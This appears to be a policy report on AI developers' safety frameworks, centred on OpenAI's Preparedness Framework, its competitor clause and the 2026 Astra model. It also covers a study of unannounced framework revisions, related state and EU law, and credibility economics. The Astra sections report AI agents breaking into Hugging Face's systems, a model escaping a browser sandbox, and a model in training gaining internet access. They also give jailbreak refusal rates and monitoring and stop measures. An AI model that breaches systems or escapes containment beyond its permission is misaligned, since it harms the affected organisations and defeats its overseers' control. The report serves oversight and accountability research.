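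Persuasion is back in scope, but the document requires little of OpenAI on manipulation. It describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks and weapons and three partly provisional ones for loss of control, but none for manipulation, so no level of persuasive ability triggers any particular safeguard. OpenAI calls its approach here "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be for the other three dangers, but not yet for manipulation.

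OpenAI wrote the document for both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, and does not say which led it to include manipulation. The European code is the more likely reason, because it lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, while the California law defines catastrophic risk by deaths and property damage.

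### The clause on careless competitors

If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, the 2025 framework also lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards it requires for that danger. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that its own change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to back this up.

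OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which could apply when a rival was only about to pass a threshold and did not require Anthropic to stay safer than the rival. OpenAI's thresholds also stay fixed, because it measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met. Fortune reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks.

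A less conspicuous sentence could have a similar effect. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other developers protect their models. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore lead the group to accept weaker ones at OpenAI without anyone invoking the clause on competitors, and it's not clear that OpenAI would then have to tell the public.

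### How much risk a second release adds

The condition about overall risk matters most, and whether a developer can meet it depends on what attackers do when they can choose between two models.

Suppose a rival releases an unprotected model that creates a 4% chance of a catastrophic attack each year. A second developer has a somewhat stronger model, which would create a 5% chance if it were unprotected and the only one available. The rival's release already creates four-fifths of that risk.

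If the models are perfect substitutes, attackers use the best one they can get, and people who would have succeeded with the rival's model succeed anyway. Releasing the second model unprotected then raises the total risk from 4% to 5%. At the other extreme, each model leads to attacks that the other would not, perhaps because different groups have access to each model or because the models are good at different steps. If the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.96 × 0.95, or 8.8%.

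The clause would not allow the second developer to drop its safeguards completely, so suppose it keeps enough to stop half the attackers. If the models are substitutes, the attackers it stops use the rival's model instead.

| Second developer's safeguards | Added risk if the models are substitutes | Added risk if the dangers add up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 point | 4.8 points |
| Stop half the attackers | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |

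With half the attackers stopped, the second developer is more protective than its rival in both columns. But if the dangers add together, the total rises by more than half, from 4% to 6.4%. The condition of staying safer than a careless rival is therefore easy to meet, and OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase would count as meaningful.

Evidence could help decide which column is closer to the truth. If anyone can download the rival's model and it is good at the same steps, the two models are nearly substitutes. If the rival serves only some countries, or its model can design a weapon but can't help when an experiment fails, the dangers will mostly add up, and could more than add up if attackers combine the two models' strengths. The answer may also change over time, because a rival that runs its model on its own servers can fix it later. The second developer's weakened safeguards would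 then be the main problem, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards in that case.

The risk grows further if several companies have such a clause. If five developers each have a well-protected model that adds 0.1 points of yearly risk, the total is 0.5%. If one developer becomes careless and its model now adds a full point, the total rises to 1.4%. The other four then loosen their safeguards one after another, until each model adds almost a full point too. The total rises to about 2.3%, 3.2%, 4.1% and finally 5%.

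Each developer has stayed slightly safer than the careless one, but the total risk is ten times what it was at the start. Each step also raises the total by a smaller percentage than the one before, from 64% for the first of the four to 22% for the last. A company that judges its effect as a proportion of the existing risk will therefore find it easier to justify loosening after others have done so. If the models were substitutes, these later steps would matter little, because the first careless release would already have added nearly all the risk. OpenAI could guard against the additive case by measuring the increase from the level of risk before the first careless release.

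OpenAI appears not to have invoked the clause so far. It would have had to say so publicly, and its August and September 2026 announcements about its most dangerous model mention no such step and describe stronger safeguards.

### High and Critical in 2026

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has applied safeguards before it was sure that a model needed them. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI described the extra protections it was adding. When it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, again as a precaution.

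Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release.

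By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored perfectly on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent ones, and during it the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended web browser and took control of the underlying computer. OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

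At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with more defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also delay legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI said the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, so it has already said it expects to relax them somewhat.

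Ordinary users get a version that refuses most such requests. In tests with known tricks for getting around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for the previous model. That rate would not be enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters, monitoring and tighter limits for suspicious accounts. Its case for release therefore depends on how well these safeguards work together, which outsiders can't judge from any single figure.

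### The instruction to halt

OpenAI left the Critical threshold unchanged as Astra approached it, and in September it applied the definition it had published in April 2025. It also did not weaken its written safeguard requirements. It is harder to determine whether OpenAI followed its own instruction for a Critical model.

The 2025 framework says to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that threshold. This was weaker than a promise, but OpenAI had not published an update when it declared Astra Critical.

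OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the latest models and a longer hold on the largest planned run. Many other jobs involving Astra were on hold until they met the new security rules, but some already met them and went ahead. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, three weeks after saying Astra might be Critical.

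OpenAI could reply that the new rules *were* the Critical standard, so each piece of work could resume once it complied. That reading is possible, and the rules were demanding, but they appeared in blog posts while the framework still described only a High standard, and OpenAI alone decided that they were enough. A reader of the framework in 2025 would probably have expected all work on Astra to stop while the company settled what Critical required. OpenAI did not loosen the rule by this report's definition, since the text stayed the same, but it did choose the interpretation that delayed its work least.

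### Stricter practice without a new framework

The August post also announced that OpenAI would "evolve" the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, treated this as a rewrite. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to that breach. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that in many cases dated from 2023.

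So far the changes all point towards more protection. OpenAI used to monitor only the training and internal use that it considered riskiest. It now monitors all testing and trial-and-error training in which its stronger models use tools, as well as every use of Astra with tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a considerable expense, and it gives the company a reason to look for savings later, as overtime bills did for the Energy Department.

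On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that these included tamper-proof records of what agents do and automatic pauses when a model misbehaves. OpenAI wanted to work towards "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. It called them an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices.

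OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out protections for research, internal use and public release. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives some of the details. After a model in training got limited access to the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company accepted that its safety-case process would slow releases.

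There is no sign yet of a new version of the Preparedness Framework, so many of the stricter practices exist only in posts that OpenAI could supersede with another post. The framework needs rewriting, because its instruction to halt until a Critical standard exists is of little use now that OpenAI has released a Critical model. OpenAI could reasonably delete that instruction if it replaced it with a published standard at least as demanding as the rules it adopted in August. Deleting it and leaving the standard to OpenAI's own judgement would loosen the rule for the next dangerous ability to reach Critical, which may be in biology or automated research.

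## What developers disclose when they change a framework, and what the law requires

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it published a list of twelve changes. The list did not mention that a 2023 promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" had been reduced to a discretionary clause on outside evaluators. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' frameworks, one commitment at a time, and found many such omissions. On the stricter of the study's two measures, developers failed to identify nearly two-thirds of their material changes.

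### Counting what a developer leaves out

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version, and the study traced twelve revisions by those seven. Zhu coded 710 commitments from these revisions, including those that appeared only in the later version. A commitment was anything the developer undertook to do, whether it wrote "must" or only "may".

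For each commitment, the study recorded whether the next version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. New commitments counted as additions. A change was material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" was therefore material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength was not. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened.

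The next step was to read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change was "announced" if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment, or the class it belonged to, had changed in that direction. It was "partially announced" if the account identified the commitment or its class but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was "silent". The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

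strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its framework when it moved from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026. It announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The share of unannounced changes is 67% if partial announcements count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 31% if they don't (the lenient rate).

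Anthropic explained at length its withdrawal of the promise to pause, so that change counted as announced. The company also dropped a rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute would trigger a full round of tests. This change was only partially announced, because the company told readers about the new schedule of Risk Reports but not that it had removed the trigger. It did not mention ending its promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

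SaferAI's researchers viewed the same revision more favorably. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) cite it as proof that a developer can change its framework transparently, because Anthropic explained its reasons publicly and at length. The two assessments are compatible, since Anthropic's account of about 14,000 words thoroughly explained why the company had loosened its policy, but readers had to compare the two versions to find out which of the old promises still held.

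### How much goes unannounced

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
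| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025–26 | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

For the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate was 64% (252 of 392 changes, 95% interval 59–69%) and the lenient rate was 30% (118 of 392, 95% interval 26–35%). These intervals treat every change as independent, although changes in the same document share authors and a changelog. Counting each revision as one observation gives a wider interval for the average strict rate, roughly 56–76%, but supports the same conclusion.

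The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. Developers tend to describe revisions by theme, so a method that splits each theme into many commitments will count more changes as unannounced. When Zhu counted whole sections, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The study gives every material change the same weight, which is a larger problem. Anthropic's withdrawal of a promise to pause training counts as much as Microsoft's decision to discuss possible improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six. A developer could explain the one change that matters, leave out twenty small ones and get a terrible score. There is some evidence that developers disclose more about important changes. They disclosed nothing about 18% of changes to thresholds and triggers,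 the lowest share of the study's nine categories, compared with 36% of changes to internal governance. The categories are small, though, and the study draws no conclusions from the differences between them.

### Which way the changes went

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%, interval 70–80%) weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Excluding changes that went in both directions lowers the share to 70%.

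The three-quarters figure for weakenings excludes 173 new commitments. If those are included, a little under half of the changes are weakenings. The count of Naver's additions is too high because its first framework survives only as a summary in English. Some weakenings also don't loosen the required safeguards, such as Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly discussions.

Counting commitments can't settle whether a framework became weaker overall. Meta added 57 in April 2026, more than any other developer, but in the same revision it changed the consequence of a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It will now release a model with that rating if it has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Whether the 57 additions make up for this change depends on what they are. Meta did at least state the change plainly in its changelog.

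Most troublingly, Zhu found that developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). In seven of the eight revisions, a larger share of weakenings than strengthenings was silent. If there were no real tendency, chance would produce that pattern in at least seven of eight revisions about 4% of the time.

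However, the difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, where developers did not mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. So they mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about the direction of weakenings. Some of the individual comparisons also rest on very few changes. OpenAI's revision had only two strengthenings, and Anthropic's 2026 revision had four, with a difference of two percentage points.

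Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One comes from Diane Vaughan's work on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a specialised organisation nobody sees everything, so whoever writes the changelog records the changes they intended and misses the rest. The other is that organisations describe themselves to outsiders more favourably than their behaviour deserves. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits the pattern better, because accidental omissions would not favour good news, but infers no motive. Employees proud of a new safety report may write more about it than about the rule it replaced, which seems at least as plausible as a decision to hide something.

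### Reliability of the coding

All these figures depend on judgements about what a reader would learn from a changelog, and no second person made those judgements independently. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had designed the rules, decided the disputed cases. Other Claude models then recoded a sample of fifty commitments and agreed closely with the final codes on whether a change was material and on its direction.

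They agreed much less on whether the developer had announced it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction, so human coders need to check the result before anyone relies on it.

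One of the removed commitments shows how hard it is to decide whether a developer announced a change. Until 2026, Anthropic said that it would delete a model's weights in some circumstances if it could not protect them adequately. When it announced the rewrite, the company did not mention deletion but said it was moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments". The study first coded this as a partial announcement and later as a full one, and both codings are defensible.

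The strict rate is fairly reliable despite these doubts. Coding by the other models gave rates of 52% and 55% on the same sample, compared with 58% in the final codes. The lenient rate is less reliable, since it fell from 53% to 30% after a review of the disputed cases. The study has no figures for other industries, so it doesn't show whether AI developers are worse at this than, for example, the NRC or a bank. Zhu published the coding sheet with quotations from both versions of each document, so the companies can contest individual codes.

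### Lists and marked-up copies

Revisions that came with an itemised list of changes had a strict rate of 61%, against 70% for those with a prose announcement. This advantage for lists is small, and with eight revisions it could easily be chance.

Zhu argues that the number of items matters more, and compares Microsoft, which listed six items for 21 changes and had a rate of 86%, with OpenAI, which listed twelve for 42 and had a rate of 57%. But both companies listed one item for every 3.5 changes, so the comparison doesn't show that listing changes in more detail helps. Across all eight revisions, the number of items per change has almost no correlation with the rate. The content of the items probably matters more. Microsoft's entry about its discussions read "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", and readers could not tell from this that the discussions would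 become less frequent.

Anthropic is the only one of the twelve developers to publish redlines, which are copies of the new text with every edit marked. It has published them for five revisions, but not for its largest, the rewrite of February 2026. The study traced one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes. The redline showed all five, while Anthropic's two written summaries clearly identified only three.

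Readers of a redline have to work out for themselves which edits matter. The redline for version 3.1 marked fifteen edits, six of them purely editorial. A company can also disclose a change completely and still understate its importance. Anthropic published a redline in May 2025 for the insider footnote, so it disclosed that revision, but it called the change minor.

Developers replaced nine files without giving them a new version number, so readers may not know to look for changes. Most of the changes were trivial, such as corrected spelling, but in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the description of which models its framework covered. The framework then no longer covered models that only equalled the capabilities of the leading ones.

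### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0 (February 2025), a model reached this threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0 (September 2025), the model must be one that "has been used" in this way, and progress must be accelerating from "historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels.

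This definition became less precise. Two other edits to the sentence may matter more than the removal of "2x", which has attracted the most attention but was only an example. One removed the word "can", so a model that *could* double the pace of research no longer reaches the threshold until somebody has used it to do so. This gives a company less time to prepare, because it crosses the threshold only after progress has sped up.

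The other edit removed the dates 2020–2024, which had fixed the baseline. If progress becomes 30% faster every year, after three years it is about 2.2 times as fast as at the start, which would have met the old example. But if "historical" comes to mean the last year or two, progress will never appear much more than 30–70% faster than the baseline, however long the acceleration continues. DeepMind may still mean 2020–2024, but then it had no obvious reason to delete the dates.

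Stelling and colleagues found other weakened commitments in version 3.0. DeepMind revised its framework while they were scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The old version named three internal councils that would review decisions, but the new one referred to an "appropriate governance function". DeepMind had said it *would* update its safety cases through adversarial testing and new threat models, and now said it *might*, if monitoring made this necessary. It merged two thresholds for cyberattacks into one and removed their numerical benchmarks. It also allowed itself to consider how much risk its model added to that of competitors, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in similar provisions.

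SaferAI's researchers acknowledged that a company can shorten a public document while keeping or even improving its internal practice, and that some of the original commitments may have been badly designed. They objected that DeepMind did not give clear reasons for the changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had fixed its commitments or weakened them.

Vague frameworks make the problem worse, because if a developer has never said how much risk it accepts, nobody can show that a revision increased the amount. The median score among the twelve frameworks was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. None reached 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept.

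DeepMind's next revision, version 3.1 of April 2026, strengthened ten commitments, added eleven and weakened six, so frameworks don't only get weaker over time. It also had the lowest silent revision rate of the eight on either reading. But DeepMind still did not fully announce any of the six weakenings, although it announced eight of the ten strengthenings. Across the two revisions, it fully announced 11 of 17 strengthenings and none of 23 weakenings. This is the clearest case of the uneven disclosure that Zhu describes, and disagreements between coders can't easily explain all of it.

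### xAI's revisions without an account

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has revised its framework four times and never published a changelog, an announcement or any other description of what it changed. Because the silent revision rate compares changes with an account of them, Zhu could not calculate one for xAI and left the company out of the totals. This flatters the industry somewhat. If xAI's 88 changes counted as silent, the overall strict rate would rise from 64% to 71% and the lenient rate from 30% to 43%.

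In the February 2025 draft of its framework, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by trying to defeat them. In August it said only that it "may" give vetted experts or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications, as Stelling and colleagues report. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies with a statement that it "may notify" them. Because the February document was labelled a draft, xAI could say that it had never fully adopted these commitments. The company strengthened ten other commitments in August, but it left readers to find all of these changes themselves.

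The revision of 30 June 2026 was larger. It weakened 24 commitments, strengthened ten and added ten. xAI had previously said that it would release a model only if its "dishonesty rate" was below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That limit was lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have met it. xAI replaced it with a promise to judge each identified risk against acceptance criteria that include a margin of security, which may cover more dangers and could be stricter in practice. But only xAI can tell whether it has met the new criteria, whereas any outsider able to run MASK could have checked the old one.

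### Duties under three sets of rules

Frameworks used to be purely voluntary. California, the European Union and New York now have rules about them, including what a developer must do when it changes one.

| | California (SB 53) | EU Code of Practice | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force since 1 January 2026 | Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
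| After a revision | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Write a changelog and send the update to the AI Office within five business days | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Who can read it | The public | The AI Office, with public summaries only where needed | The public |
| Does it forbid loosening? | No | Not expressly, but risks must remain acceptable | Apparently not |

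The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It must describe their capability thresholds and safeguards, but the law lets the companies set the level of both. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a "material modification", publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law does not define a material modification.

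The law doesn't forbid a developer from loosening its framework. A developer could double a threshold and comply by publishing the new number with a paragraph of reasons. The law sets no standard for those reasons, so "Our competitors have no such rule" would presumably be enough. The 30 days run from the modification, so a company could apparently loosen a rule, act under the looser version and explain the change three weeks later. The text doesn't specify which version binds the company in between.

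The requirement to *comply* with the framework has more force. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. For the smallest company covered, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Even so, the law lets companies loosen a rule openly but not ignore it secretly, which is better than having no check on either. Unfortunately, it also rewards companies for promising less, because a developer can break a strict, precise framework in many provable ways but can hardly break a promise to act "as appropriate".

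Microsoft went from holding discussions every six months to holding them every year, and gave its regulatory obligations as the reason. California and the European code both require a yearly review, but neither stops a company from holding reviews more often, so a legal minimum helped Microsoft justify holding fewer discussions.

Developers can also keep their legal commitments in a separate document from their better-known ones. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under California's law, a company might loosen its better-known policy without having to justify the change. Anthropic has kept the two fairly close so far. On 24 July 2026 it revised a threshold in the compliance document to match a change it had made to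 the main policy 16 days earlier. It also promises a changelog for the compliance document, which California's law doesn't require. But Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document, so readers can't check the company's account of what it changed.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, it creates no new obligations but helps companies show that they meet their existing ones under the EU's AI Act. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter*, signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps the systemic risks from their models acceptable, updating it, and notifying the EU's AI Office. Zhu reports that these commitments include an assessment at least every twelve months, a changelog stating how and why the framework changed,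 and submission within five business days. METR (2025) turned the code into an outline for a framework, with separate headings for what prompts a reassessment, what the reassessment must contain, and the changelog.

Europe comes closest to limiting what a developer may change. If a company loosened its framework so far that the risks were no longer acceptable, or fell well behind other developers, the AI Office could object to the revised framework itself, not only to the explanation for it. Much would depend on who defines "acceptable", and xAI's new criteria suggest that developers will describe it in very general terms if they can. The public would also see less than in California, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where necessary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

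New York's RAISE Act largely copies California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists the same yearly review and the same 30-day deadline for publishing a material modification with a justification. The law firm Davis Polk adds that large developers must comply with their frameworks and may not make materially false statements. A developer will therefore be about as free to loosen its framework in New York as in California, as long as it gives a reason. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Congress could still override both state laws. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reported in March 2026 that the White House had urged Congress to override state rules on AI.

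### Enforcement and a proposed duty to list changes

By late 2026, New York could not have penalised anyone, and the European Commission had held its powers for only a few months. California's attorney general has been able to act since January. Zhu described the Californian and European duties in September and mentioned no case over a revised framework, though the study was not about enforcement.

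xAI's June 2026 revision looks like an obvious candidate. If the Californian law covers the company, and if weakening 24 commitments is a material modification, xAI owed the public a justification by 30 July. The study's search found none. That isn't proof of a violation, because xAI may have published one somewhere else or may argue that the changes were not material. The attorney general could find out by asking, and the answer would help to define a term that the legislature left open.

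The law has not visibly made developers' accounts more complete either. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five afterwards. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind are in both groups, and each revision made different changes, so the comparison can't show that the law made things worse. The results are consistent with Zhu's argument that California asked for the wrong thing when it required a justification. A company can explain very well why it changed its framework without disclosing most of the changes.

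The study therefore proposes that developers should have to list every material change and its direction. It adds that a redline would satisfy this duty, but the redline it examined did not show the direction of two of the five changes. It would be better to require both, so that readers could find the material changes without reading through punctuation corrections and could check the redline for anything the list left out. For Anthropic's 86 changes, the list might take a few pages, which is short compared with the 14,000 words the company had already written.

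If developers had to label each framework change "stricter" or "looser," they would still be free to loosen their rules, and they would argue about whether a change loosened a rule or only clarified it. But the labels would be covered by California's existing prohibition on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

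## How revision affects credibility

A developer can accurately list every change to its framework and still leave people less willing to rely on the next version. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, because governments and central banks also make promises that they can later withdraw. We can't use their models to estimate how much trust an AI developer loses by loosening a rule, but the models help explain which kinds of loosening should reduce trust most.

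### Promises that become unattractive to keep

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can make a sensible promise, learn nothing new, and still prefer to break it later. One of their examples is patents. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will spend money on research. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to cancel the patent. Inventors who expect this will do less research. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent, because the plan that was best when it was made is no longer best when it has to be carried out.

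A promise to pause AI development works in much the same way. The developer gets many of the benefits early, when engineers join the company and legislators turn to other problems. It has to pause only when a model is ready and the safeguards are not, and by then nobody can take the benefits back. Even an honest developer would therefore be tempted to withdraw the promise. Kydland and Prescott likewise wanted to limit policymakers' discretion without assuming that policymakers were "stupid or evil".

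A developer that changes its danger threshold keeps more credibility if it has learned that the threshold was too cautious than if it has found that pausing is expensive. It could have predicted the expense when it promised to pause.

The article's main example was inflation. Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment for a while, because workers and employers have already agreed on wages, so a central bank that has promised stable prices is tempted to break its word. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, use a version of this model in which, leaving out random shocks, society's loss is

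L = π²/2 − χ(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and χ is the value of each point of surprise inflation. Say χ is 4. If people expect no inflation, the bank does best by choosing 4%, which changes the loss from 0 to −8, a gain. But people can work this out too. Once they expect 4%, the bank still chooses 4%, nobody is surprised, and the loss is 8. Everyone would have been better off if the bank had been unable to break its promise.

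If outsiders expect a developer to loosen its safety framework under pressure, they stop relying on it, and the developer gets little benefit from having committed to it. The developer still has a strong incentive to loosen the framework when a deadline arrives.

Kydland and Prescott suggested that rules should be simple, so that people notice when a policymaker departs from them, and slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested a two-year delay before new rules took effect. Even a six-month delay would have prevented Anthropic from narrowing its insider rule eight days before announcing that it had activated the safeguards.

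### Why an exit should cost something

A rule that is slow to change can do a lot of damage in an emergency. Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise in 1992, which Mihov and Sibert summarise. A government appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does, and normally leaves the banker alone. The government can override the banker when a large shock hits the economy, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. In extreme cases, the banker gives way to avoid being overridden. Lohmann showed that this arrangement works better than appointing a banker whom nobody can override, if the government chooses the right penalty and banker.

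Some invented numbers illustrate why the penalty for loosening a rule matters. Suppose a developer gains 2 units from loosening a rule in an ordinary year, when doing so harms the public. In a rare year, the rule itself has become dangerous, perhaps because it keeps a model from people who need it to repair a serious security flaw, and the developer gains 10 units from loosening it. With no penalty, the developer loosens the rule every year. An absolute ban would prevent this even in the rare year. With a penalty of 5 units, the developer loosens the rule only in the rare year, when the public is better off without it.

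The cost also has to fall on the decision-makers. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) points out that a cost shared by all of society isn't enough to make a policymaker use an escape clause properly. Its example of a suitable penalty is a pay cut for the policymaker, with the savings going to the government's budget. An AI company could similarly make its executives forfeit pay. Cutting its safety research would be a bad penalty, because the public would bear much of the harm.

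OpenAI's clause on competitors and Anthropic's old footnote have a weaker penalty. Both require the company to acknowledge what it has done, so the main deterrent to using them is embarrassment, which a company can reduce considerably with a well-written explanation.

Obstfeld also found that an escape clause can backfire badly. He studied countries that had fixed their exchange rates but could devalue in a crisis. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which make the fixed rate more painful to maintain and a devaluation more likely. With the same penalty for devaluing, a country might therefore keep its promise nearly all the time, or end up much worse off than if it could not devalue at all.

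In the developer's case, rivals could play the part of the workers. If they expect the developer to loosen its rule, they may hurry to keep up, and the developer's gain from loosening in an ordinary year might rise from 2 to 6. This is more than the exit cost of 5, so the developer loosens the rule, as the rivals expected. If they instead expect it to keep the rule, the gain stays at 2 and the developer keeps it. An exit cost of 8 would prevent loosening in an ordinary year and still allow it in the rare year, but nobody can set a real penalty this precisely. Mihov and Sibert make a similar criticism of Lohmann's model.

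They also worry about vague conditions. The British Treasury may give the Bank of England instructions on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government could claim that an ordinary recession qualifies. Whether OpenAI can reduce its safeguards after a rival's release without "meaningfully" increasing the overall risk is at least as open to argument. But the Treasury has to overrule a separate institution in public, whereas an AI developer decides for itself whether the conditions for relaxing its safeguards have been met.

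### What to infer from a loosening

*An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) treats credibility as a matter of degree, measured by the chance that a policymaker will go back on a plan in any given period. If a developer has a 20% chance of dropping a promise each year, the promise has about a one-in-three chance of lasting five years.

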